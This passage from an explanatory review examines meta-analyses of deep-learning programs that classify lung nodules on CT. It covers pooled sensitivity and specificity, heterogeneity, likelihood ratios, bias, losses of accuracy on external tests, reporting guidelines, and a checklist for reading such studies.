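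### Why reviewers pool sensitivity and specificity together

Averaging sensitivity and specificity separately across the two tests of LCP-CNN described earlier makes the program look much worse than it is. One test had a sensitivity of 37% and a specificity of 98%, and the other had a sensitivity of nearly 100% and a specificity of 28%. The averages are about 68% and 63%, which in the two-curve model corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.7. But both results fit a curve with an AUC of 0.89, on which a specificity of 63% comes with a sensitivity of 92%. The averages fall short because an ROC curve bulges upward, so the midpoint between two of its points lies below it.

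Reviewers usually fit a bivariate model, which treats each study's sensitivity and specificity as a pair. They first convert both to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). ROC curves are much straighter on this scale, so an average stays closer to the curve. The model estimates the average of each measure, how much each varies between studies, and the correlation between them. The correlation is usually negative because studies use different thresholds. Most of these models also use random effects, so each study can have its own true accuracy.

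### Four sets of pooled results

The newest meta-analysis, by Oke Dimas Asmara of Frisius Medical Center in the Netherlands and colleagues, appeared in June 2026 and covered 21 studies with 7,454 nodules, according to AuntMinnie. All the studies tested neural networks on outside data, and their diagnoses came from pathology, at least two years of follow-up, or both. The pooled sensitivity was 88%, the specificity 75% and the AUC 0.89. The positive likelihood ratio was 3.55 and the negative likelihood ratio 0.16.

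Wulaningsih and colleagues had found almost the same averages in 2024 from 17 studies with 9,884 nodules. An earlier version of their review, a 2023 preprint by Watkins, Akram and colleagues titled *Deep learning-based computer-aided diagnostic models versus other methods for predicting malignancy risk*, pooled 20 studies. The published review also cites a smaller 2022 meta-analysis by Forte and colleagues.

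| Meta-analysis | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forte and colleagues, 2022 | 6 | 94% | 69% | 0.90 |
| Watkins and colleagues, 2023 preprint | 20 | 87% | 80% | 0.90 |
| Wulaningsih and colleagues, 2024 | 17 | 88% | 77% | 0.86 |
| Asmara and colleagues, 2026 | 21 | 88% | 75% | 0.89 |

The first three rows largely repeat the same evidence. For example, five of Forte's six studies are also among the 17 in the 2024 review. The last row is more independent. In Asmara's review, 17 of the 21 studies were in Asian populations, while only four of the studies in the 2024 review included Asian data, so the two reviews can share at most eight studies.

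### How much the results vary

The studies behind these averages reported very different results. Reviewers usually measure this with I², the share of the variation between studies that chance within each study can't explain. They calculate it from Q, the sum of the squared differences between each study's result and the average, each divided by that study's variance. If 21 studies all measured the same true value, Q would be about 20, one less than the number of studies, and I² = (Q − 20) / Q would be about zero. Asmara and colleagues reported an I² above 90%, which for 21 studies means that Q was more than 200.

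In the 2024 review, I² was 90% for sensitivity and 99% for specificity. I² doesn't measure how far apart the results were, but the confidence interval gives a rough idea. Average specificity across 24 data sets was 77%, with a confidence interval from 68% to 84%. If nearly all of that uncertainty comes from differences between the data sets, as an I² of 99% suggests, specificity in the next data set could be anywhere from about 25% to 97%. A hospital can therefore predict little about its own specificity from the average.

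Geography, like prevalence, had no clear effect on the results. Wulaningsih and colleagues suspect that the results varied mainly because studies chose different thresholds, since some fixed specificity at 90% and others used a very low cutoff to rule cancer out. They did not test this, because the thresholds were too varied to group.

Only eight of Asmara's 21 studies focused on thresholds defined in advance. Some of the other 13 may have chosen their thresholds using the test nodules, which would make the pooled figures slightly too high. Specificity was 83% in studies that reported using convolutional networks, a common design for images, and 58% in studies that did not report a design. This is weak evidence that convolutional networks are better, because some studies in the second group may also have used them, and a gap in specificity alone could come from different thresholds.

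### Ruling cancer out and confirming it

Asmara and colleagues concluded that current programs may help rule out cancer but are not specific enough to confirm it. Whether this holds depends on how common cancer is among the patients, and prevalence in the studies they reviewed ranged from 5.7% to 91.5%. The table applies the two pooled likelihood ratios to several starting risks of cancer.

| Risk of cancer before the test | Risk after a "benign" result | Risk after a "malignant" result |
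|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| 5.7% | 1.0% | 18% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 54% |
| 50% | 14% | 78% |
| 91.5% | 63% | 97% |

The conclusion holds at the lowest prevalence, where a "malignant" result is wrong more than four times out of five and a "benign" one lowers the risk of cancer to about 1%. At the highest prevalence, a nodule that the program calls benign is still more likely to be cancer than not.

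With these ratios, a "benign" result brings the risk below 5%, the American threshold for follow-up scans, only if it started below about 25%. A "malignant" result brings it above 65%, the American threshold for considering surgery, only if it started above about 34%. The conclusion therefore fits screening, but 15 of the 21 studies used patients from outside screening. (The calculation assumes that the ratios stay the same at every prevalence, which is unlikely, since the mix of nodules changes too.)

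Even in screening, the risk of cancer after a "benign" result can be low although the program misses many cancers. Among 1,000 nodules with a prevalence of 5.7%, the program would clear about 707 benign nodules and seven of the 57 cancers. Most clinics would want to miss fewer than one cancer in eight, but lowering the threshold would reduce specificity, as described earlier.

### Similar averages, different conclusions

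Watkins and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the programs' performance "justifies wider and more routine deployment". In the published version, they wrote more cautiously that it "potentially justifies" wider use alongside experienced doctors. Asmara's team found nearly the same averages but saw only a supporting role for the programs in ruling cancer out.

Much of the difference is because the teams studied different questions. Asmara and colleagues assessed whether a "malignant" result is reliable enough to act on. The 2024 review compared programs with doctors and with formulas such as the Brock model, and a program can outperform these without being reliable enough to confirm cancer.

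| Method (2024 review) | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks and similar programs | 88% | 77% | 0.86 |
| Doctors alone | 79% | 81% | 0.83 |
| Clinical risk formulas | 77% | 72% | 0.79 |

The programs caught more cancers than the doctors but raised more false alarms, so part of their lead in sensitivity comes from a lower threshold. In the two-curve model, moving the programs to the doctors' specificity of 81% would lower their sensitivity to about 85% and cut their lead from nine points to six. The doctors and the programs also did not always judge the same patients. *Comparative performance of AI and radiologists in diagnosing pulmonary nodules on CT*, another meta-analysis, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, found no significant difference between AI-assisted diagnosis and doctors on any measure, although sensitivity was slightly higher with AI.

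The advantage over doctors may also depend on the setting. For nodules found by chance, Wulaningsih and colleagues report a pooled AUC of 0.74 for the programs and 0.77 for doctors. They also report a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% for these nodules. A normally shaped ROC curve through that point has an area of at least 0.80, so the AUC must describe a different curve. It may cover different data sets or only part of the curve. Until someone explains the discrepancy, neither the AUC nor the sensitivity and specificity are a good basis for deploying software in ordinary hospitals, where doctors find about five patients with a malignant nodule for every one found by screening.

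The programs' advantage over the formulas depended on which data the team included. The programs were 33.8% more sensitive in the preprint but 14.5% more sensitive in the published version. The formulas' pooled sensitivity was very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 45% to 93%, so a few data sets could change it substantially. The number of nodules fell from 87,976 to 9,884 between the two versions, mostly because one study's count dropped from 64,898 to 220. That study reported only AUCs, so the drop did not affect the pooled sensitivity or specificity.

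One of the published review's six authors works for Optellum and was also the preprint's first author. Three of the 17 studies tested the company's LCP-CNN. This is a reason to prefer the more cautious conclusion, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

The 11.6% gain in sensitivity over doctors is a relative increase, from 79% to 88%, or nine percentage points. Later papers can also distort pooled figures. *Emerging technologies in thoracic surgery* (2026) reports gains of "+11.6% in sensitivity and +7%–14% in specificity" from a systematic review that is probably this one. If so, the second figure is wrong, because the gain in specificity was 7.4% over formulas, the 14.5% gain was in sensitivity, and the programs were less specific than doctors.

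### Risk of bias and missing studies

Reviewers rate each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its methods pushed the result in one direction. The 2024 review used QUADAS-2, a tool for diagnostic studies that covers how researchers chose patients, ran the test, established the true diagnosis, and handled patients who dropped out or received different checks. The team rated most of the studies as low risk overall, but rated the risk from patient selection as unclear in nine of the 17.

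That gap matters because the choice of patients largely determines how hard the benign nodules are to recognise. Three of the studies also tested their programs elsewhere but compared them with doctors or formulas on patients from the same group as the training data. None of the data sets covered ground-glass (hazy) nodules, which are often malignant when they persist. QUADAS-2 dates from 2011 and has no question about data leakage, so a study with a serious leak could still receive a good rating.

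These ratings are much milder than those of Geppert and colleagues, but the two reviews covered different programs and study designs, so the difference doesn't show that one team was too lenient.

Publication bias arises when studies with poor results are less likely to be published. Reviewers can check for it with Deeks' test, which plots each study's diagnostic odds ratio (the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative one) against a measure of its size. If small studies with weak results are missing, the remaining small ones will tend to have unusually high odds ratios. The 2024 review obtained a p-value of 0.08 and reported no evidence of publication bias. But the test has little power with so few and such varied studies. Many reviewers use a cutoff of 0.10 for that reason, and by that standard there was some sign of bias.

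Deeks' test also can't detect selective reporting within a study. If a team tries 20 designs and publishes only the best one, the other 19 go unreported even though the study itself is published.

### Accuracy in external tests of imaging software

Reviews of medical imaging in general show how often published accuracy falls on new patients. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, compared internal and external results for 86 algorithms from 83 studies.

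| Change from internal to external test | Algorithms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any decrease | 70 | 81% |
| Decrease of 0.05 or more | 42 | 49% |
| Decrease of 0.10 or more | 21 | 24% |

If internal scores were unbiased and the new patients no harder to judge, about half of the algorithms would have scored lower by chance. No study characteristic explained the size of the drop. Performance on new patients may be worse than the review found, because the review could include only published external tests.

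A fall in accuracy can affect sensitivity and specificity differently. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* reports a pooled sensitivity of 89% and specificity of 83% in internal tests, and 83% and 85% in external tests. The AUC fell only from 0.93 to 0.90, but the share of cancers missed rose from 11% to 17%. The two groups contained different studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

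Many programs are never tested on outside data. Wulaningsih and colleagues read 69 papers in full and rejected 30 because they lacked either a test on outside data or a comparison with doctors or existing formulas. *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging* also reports that many studies relied on internal results, which may overestimate accuracy, and that surprisingly few compared programs with expert clinicians.

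### Claims of superiority

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image analysis. More than 80% claimed that a new method was better than earlier ones, but only 13% of the 126 classification papers tested for statistical significance. The typical improvement in accuracy was 0.01, and the typical test set had 500 images.

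The team then estimated the chance that the second-best method in a paper was really at least as good as the top-scoring one. This depends on how often both methods are right about the same image, because only the images on which they differ can separate them. Suppose one method classifies 425 of 500 images correctly, the other 420, and both are right on 335. The first method alone is then right on 90 images, and the second alone on 85. The standard deviation of the difference is about √(90 + 85), or 13 images, so a lead of five could easily be due to chance. The chance that the second method is at least as good is about 35%.

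Of the 43 classification papers with enough information for this calculation, 86% had a chance of a false claim above 5%, and 58% had a chance above 30%. Papers rarely report how often two methods are right together, so the team estimated it from 12 other imaging tasks. Higher and lower estimates led to the same conclusion. Christodoulou and colleagues calculate that demonstrating a gain of 0.01 takes at least eight times the typical 500 images, and about 9,500 in the example above. No public set of diagnosed lung nodules described here is that large.

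### What the reporting rules require

Four sets of guidelines apply to papers on nodule classifiers. Three list what authors should report, and PROBAST+AI helps reviewers judge a study's quality.

| Guideline | Purpose | Requirements that matter most for nodule classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM | Reporting AI studies in medical imaging | Source of the true labels; how the data were split and whether by image, patient or hospital; how the team chose the final model; external testing |
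| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting models that predict a diagnosis or outcome | Sample size; missing data; any balancing of the classes; calibration; performance with confidence intervals, including in subgroups |
| STARD-AI | Reporting diagnostic accuracy studies of AI | Flow of patients through the study; whether the threshold was set in advance; a table of results against true diagnoses |
| PROBAST+AI | Judging prediction models and their tests | Suitability of patients and data; quality of the diagnoses; too few cases; overfitting and leakage in the analysis |

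The current version of CLAIM also recommends the terms "internal testing" and "external testing" instead of "validation". The change addresses the confusion described earlier, which *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2020) documented in imaging papers.

These guidelines make a study easier to check but do not by themselves improve it. A paper could follow CLAIM exactly and still report an image-level split that makes its result worthless, though readers could then at least spot the fault.

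### Whether authors comply

The nodule studies in these meta-analyses often left out basic information. Many did not include the table comparing test results with true diagnoses that diagnostic reporting rules call for, so Wulaningsih and colleagues had to reconstruct the counts from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. About a third of Asmara's studies apparently did not report the design of their network. Those studies could not have followed STARD-AI or PROBAST+AI, which appeared after Asmara's search in January 2025. Reviewers have started to apply these tools. For example, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* uses PROBAST+AI to assess 13 breast-imaging studies.

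The MICCAI conference's reproducibility checklist asks authors to report variation, such as error bars, along with average results. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) checked all 221 papers on segmentation (outlining structures in images) from the 2023 meeting. More than half reported no variation, and only one gave a confidence interval. The team reconstructed intervals for 77 papers and found that the typical interval was three times as wide as the gap between the two best methods.

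Classification papers did somewhat better. Of those that reported any uncertainty, 12% gave confidence intervals, but none gave a standard deviation from an independent test set. Some used the spread between cross-validation folds instead. MICCAI papers mostly present new methods, so reporting may be better in clinical journals.

Companies face one stricter rule, as the FDA requires confidence intervals when they submit an AI device for approval, according to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026). But an interval reflects only the patients in the test, and the manufacturer chooses those patients. Hahn and colleagues also cite a study of more than 500 AI products cleared by the FDA, fewer than a third of which had been tested on prospectively collected data.

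### A checklist for reading a nodule-classifier paper

Each row gives a fault and an example of its effect from the studies and calculations described so far. Faults can occur together, so their effects may add up.

| Question to ask | Fault if the answer is no | Example of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Did the team keep all images of a patient on one side of the split? | Patient-level leakage | Accuracy 25 to 30 points too high on lung nodules |
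| Did it select measurements and balance the classes only within the training data? | Leakage during preparation | AUC up to 0.15 too high from selection and up to 0.34 from oversampling |
| Did it choose the final design without using the test results? | Picking the best of many designs | 20 designs with a true accuracy of 80% yield a "best" score of about 85% on 200 cases |
| Did it fix the threshold before testing? | Fitting the threshold to the test cases | Sensitivity 6 points too high in samples of 100 people, in a study of depression screening |
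| Do the labels come from tissue or at least two years of follow-up? | Mistaking agreement with radiologists for accuracy | One network scored an AUC of 0.90 on rated nodules and 0.71 on diagnosed ones, partly because of the labels |
| Did it keep the doubtful nodules and compare the program with a simple size cutoff? | Testing only easy cases | A six-point lead over a size cutoff shrank to less than one point |
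| Does the paper give sensitivity and specificity at the same threshold, along with the prevalence? | Hiding the errors in a single figure | Calling every nodule benign is 95% accurate when 5% are malignant |
| Were there enough cancers, and does the paper give a confidence interval based on them? | Too few cancers | Missing none of 30 cancers is compatible with missing 10% in practice |
| Did the team test the finished program, at that threshold, on patients from elsewhere? | No external test | Half of 86 imaging algorithms lost at least 0.05 |
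| Did it check the predicted risks against the local cancer rate? | Poor calibration | Only about 5% of nodules scored at around 25% were cancer in a simulated hospital population |
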